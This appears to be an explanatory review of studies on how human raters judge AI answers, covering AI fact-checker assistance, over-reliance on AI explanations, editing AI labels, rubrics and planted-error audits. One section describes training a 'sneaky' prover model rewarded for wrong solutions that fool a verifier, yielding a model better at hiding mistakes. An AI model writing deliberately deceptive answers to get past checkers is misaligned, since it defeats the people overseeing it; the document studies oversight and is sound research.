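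The tool may be less useful on specialist subjects, since SAFE did poorly on the research reports in *DeepFact*. Findeis and colleagues used their tool to replace human raters, so they didn't test whether seeing its results would help raters do better.

Software and people can also divide the work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among raters.

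The researchers used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the human majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The overall gain is then

gain = share of sentences given to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those sentences).

People judged about 15% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them, so the overall gain was 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. The combination also needs far less human work, because people don't have to judge the other 85%. (The researchers chose the 62% threshold partly because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.)

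Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see web pages and quotations the AI had found. But these raters came from the same pool as the earlier ones and worked later, so some had more practice. In a further round, the combination reached 90.3% with raters who had no help, so practice may explain much of the improvement.

The method worked because the AI's confidence showed where people were likely to do better. This was harder in later projects. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgments added only 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy, and people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items.

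In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, signs of deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and the majority verdict of three people on 62.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 ways of setting up that choice, but even with the best rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than using the better of the two sources for every item.

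### Evidence or a verdict

Raters seem to benefit most from seeing evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Jain and colleagues showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for sentences where its confidence was low. Individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help, and 73.3% of the time when they saw search results and selected quotations but no reasoning or verdict. No other version significantly improved accuracy.

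Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 84% to 86% accurate when the AI was right. But they were significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, which roughly cancelled out the gain. Showing raters two opposing arguments from the AI avoided this harm but did not help them.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately. They asked 308 people eight difficult questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, people saw an AI answer of at most 180 words before choosing their own. Half the AI's answers were wrong. Every AI answer came with an explanation, three links to relevant sources, both or neither.

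People accepted 78% of wrong answers that had no explanation or links, 83% of those with only an explanation, and 68% of those with only links. The links added about 20 seconds per question. When wrong answers had both, people accepted 77%, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the links.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and some may have used the links only as a sign of quality. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them, though those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. They still got most of these questions wrong, although the sources were generally accurate and relevant.

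Visible contradictions also made people more cautious. In the Brazil example, the AI answered "yes" but then gave population figures showing Brazil had only about half the total. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which occurred in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap. They suggest that software could highlight contradictions. Highlighting could be more useful in a long answer, where conflicting statements may be pages apart.

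The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to or took from people's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 |
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | +6.2 | +10.0 |
| An explanation (Kim and colleagues) | +11.0 | −4.6 |
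| Three suggested answers with reasons (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| A task split into steps, most of them already filled in (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

Every kind of help in the table improved accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people did better with links and no worse with quotations, but the other three made them less accurate. (The gain of 2.5 points for quotations could be due to chance.)

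Shi and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by listing the three suggested answers in random order and hiding how confident the AI was in each. But when the AI's top answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters rarely picked the right one. On a set of questions about deception, they picked it only 11% of the time.

The researchers caution that their comparison was observational, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. The AI answers they used for comparison came from separate runs, sometimes with web search, and weren't always the advice that raters saw. Raters with help also missed more unsafe plans. The majority verdict was correct for 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% when the task was split into steps.

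A developer who measures only overall accuracy could overlook this harm. If the AI is right on a share a of the items, and help changes people's accuracy by R points on those items and W points on the rest, then

overall change = a × R + (1 − a) × W.

For the three suggested answers, this gives 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or about −0.8 points. If the AI were right 95% of the time and affected raters in the same way, the overall change would be +6.1 points, but raters would correct only 21% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37% if they worked alone. The more accurate the AI is, the more easily its help can raise overall accuracy even though raters catch fewer of its errors than they would alone.

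If the assistant shares a blind spot with the model that wrote the answer, a rater who follows the assistant will approve false claims, and training on those ratings will reward those claims.

### Editing an AI's labels

Raters can also save time by correcting labels that an AI has already assigned. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, as part of TREC, a long-running series of tests of search technology. Human judges read a sentence from an AI answer and a passage it cited, then decided whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partly or not at all. They worked from scratch on 22 topics and saw GPT-4o's label first on 14 others.

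Human and GPT-4o labels matched 56% of the time when people worked from scratch and 72% when they edited GPT-4o's labels. The topics also differed, which may explain some of the increase. Higher agreement doesn't show that the labels became more accurate, because people who keep an AI's label agree with it whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose a person answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If the person copies the AI's label on a random half of the questions, agreement rises to 87%, but the person's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%.

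Copying could also improve accuracy if the AI is better than the person, and the TREC data provide some evidence that it was. Another judge, who did not know the earlier labels, reassessed 537 cases where GPT-4o and the first judge had disagreed. In cases where people had worked from scratch, this judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first judge 31%. But the reassessment left out cases where GPT-4o and the first judge had agreed, so it can't show how often people copied a mistake.

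Thakur and colleagues also report that some human judges erred because they missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, although passages typically had only 500 to 1,000 characters, or roughly 80 to 170 words. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of the sentence it was judging. If a person and an AI both pay less attention to endings, they could miss the same error without either copying the other.

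### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can also change the answers instead of the raters' tools. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that others could check easily, a quality they call legibility.

The researchers repeated two training steps. They first trained a small AI model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In its helpful role, the prover was rewarded most for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. In its "sneaky" role, it was rewarded most for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. In the next round, they trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, which made it harder to fool.

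The researchers then asked people with limited time to judge the solutions. As training progressed, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although the training had used only an AI verifier. They judged the sneaky ones less accurately, so the same method also produced a model that was better at hiding mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues found that a model trained only to get the right answer produced solutions that people found hard to judge, but it solved more problems than a model trained for legibility. They call this lost accuracy a "legibility tax". The model trained for legibility still solved more problems than the model before training.

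The result is harder to apply to long factual answers. A reader can check a step in a school mathematics problem by working through it, but a clearly written sentence can still contain a false date. The method also requires known correct answers during training. A more legible factual answer might state each claim separately, with its source beside it, so that a rater can check it quickly.

Shorter answers are easier to check because they contain fewer claims. In the earlier example, a rater with time for five checks misses an average of 1.5 errors in the 20-claim answer and 5.5 in the 60-claim one. Cutting the long answer to 20 claims would remove four errors, but also 36 true claims that the user may have wanted.

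When Kim and colleagues removed the explanation from answers but kept the links, people accepted fewer wrong answers (68% instead of 77%) but also fewer right ones (73% instead of 80%). Overall accuracy hardly changed, at about 53% without the explanation and 52% with it. The shorter answers made people more sceptical but not clearly better at telling right from wrong. Friedman and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for short explanations.

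### Rubrics

A rubric, a list of points on which raters must judge an answer, can help them find errors if it specifies what to look for. Raters can check "Does the answer date the Treaty of Versailles to 1919?" in seconds, but "Is the answer accurate?" leaves them to find every false claim themselves. In Wu and Aji's study, a separate accuracy score alone did little to help the crowd workers.

The CriticGPT study provides some evidence that specific questions help. Contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug the researchers had described to them than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, but in these cases the contractors could check the critiques against a known bug.

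Someone still has to write the rubric, and a detailed one can take hours. The writing time per rating falls if many answers share a prompt. If an expert spends three hours on a rubric and raters use it for 100 answers to the same question, the rubric adds less than two minutes of expert time per answer. Collecting one comparison for each of 100 different prompts would require 100 rubrics.

A rubric also covers only the facts its author thought of, so it can catch a wrong answer to the main question but not an invented statistic in an aside. Much of the risk in a long answer may be in such asides, where Niwa and colleagues found most of the false claims in the answers they examined. A rubric that seems complete might even lead raters to read the rest of the answer less carefully.

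### Audits with planted errors

Employers can measure raters' miss rates by hiding answers with known errors among their ordinary work. Suppose raters find 40 out of 100 planted errors. That result also gives an estimate of how many natural errors they overlook:

total natural errors = natural errors found / share of planted errors found.

If those raters also found ten natural errors, the estimated total is 10 / 0.4 = 25, so they probably missed about 15. This assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find, which may not be true. In the CriticGPT study, planted bugs were harder to catch and more serious than the natural bugs in the comparison. But the comparison included only natural bugs that a rater had already caught, so it left out the subtlest ones.

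An employer needs many planted errors to judge one person fairly. A rater who misses 12 out of 20 has a measured miss rate of 60%, but the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. With 100 planted errors and the same measured rate, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. Smaller tests can still show how often a group of raters misses errors.

Planted errors also give raters a reason to check facts if their pay depends on finding them. The specialists in *DeepFact* worked under such a system and still missed many of the planted errors. The incentive may have made them more careful, but subtle errors were still hard to find. Employers should include correct answers as well, since raters who lose money only for missed errors could avoid this by flagging everything.

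Audits of ordinary work can also deter careless rating. When contractors compared critiques for McAleese et al., more experienced colleagues reviewed 14% of the median contractor's tasks. In the earlier calculation, raising the audit rate from 5% to 14% would cut the penalty needed to make five extra minutes of checking worthwhile from $117 to about $42. But auditors have to check the facts too, which takes them as long as it takes raters.

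### More time and more expertise

Extra time lets raters check more claims, but they won't necessarily find more errors. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in the time people spent on a task did not consistently make them more accurate. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues took 50 minutes per answer and still missed many bugs that CriticGPT caught. The researchers attribute this mainly to short reviews with few comments, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and to the difficulty of some bugs. More time would do little to fill the gaps in knowledge.

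Having experts check everything is expensive. Checking the two 800-word answers in the earlier example takes two hours, which costs $28 at $14 an hour and $300 at $150 an hour. It would be cheaper to have ordinary raters or software pick out the doubtful claims and send only those to an expert. This would work only if they could recognise which claims were doubtful, the step that failed for Shi and colleagues. Judging sentence by sentence also costs more, as it did in *CQA-EVAL*.

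Employers can instead pay several ordinary raters to judge the same sentence. In the first round of the Google DeepMind study, a majority vote among about five raters was 5.5 points more accurate than a single rater. Voting helped because most raters were usually right, but it can't catch errors that most raters miss.

Practice may help raters more than AI does. Between the first and third rounds of that study, individual raters' accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, a larger gain than any form of AI help had produced. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters leaving. By the third round, the AI's search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the sentences the AI was unsure about, and raters who also saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those who worked alone. An employer who introduces such a tool for new raters may therefore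 need to test it again once those raters have experience.
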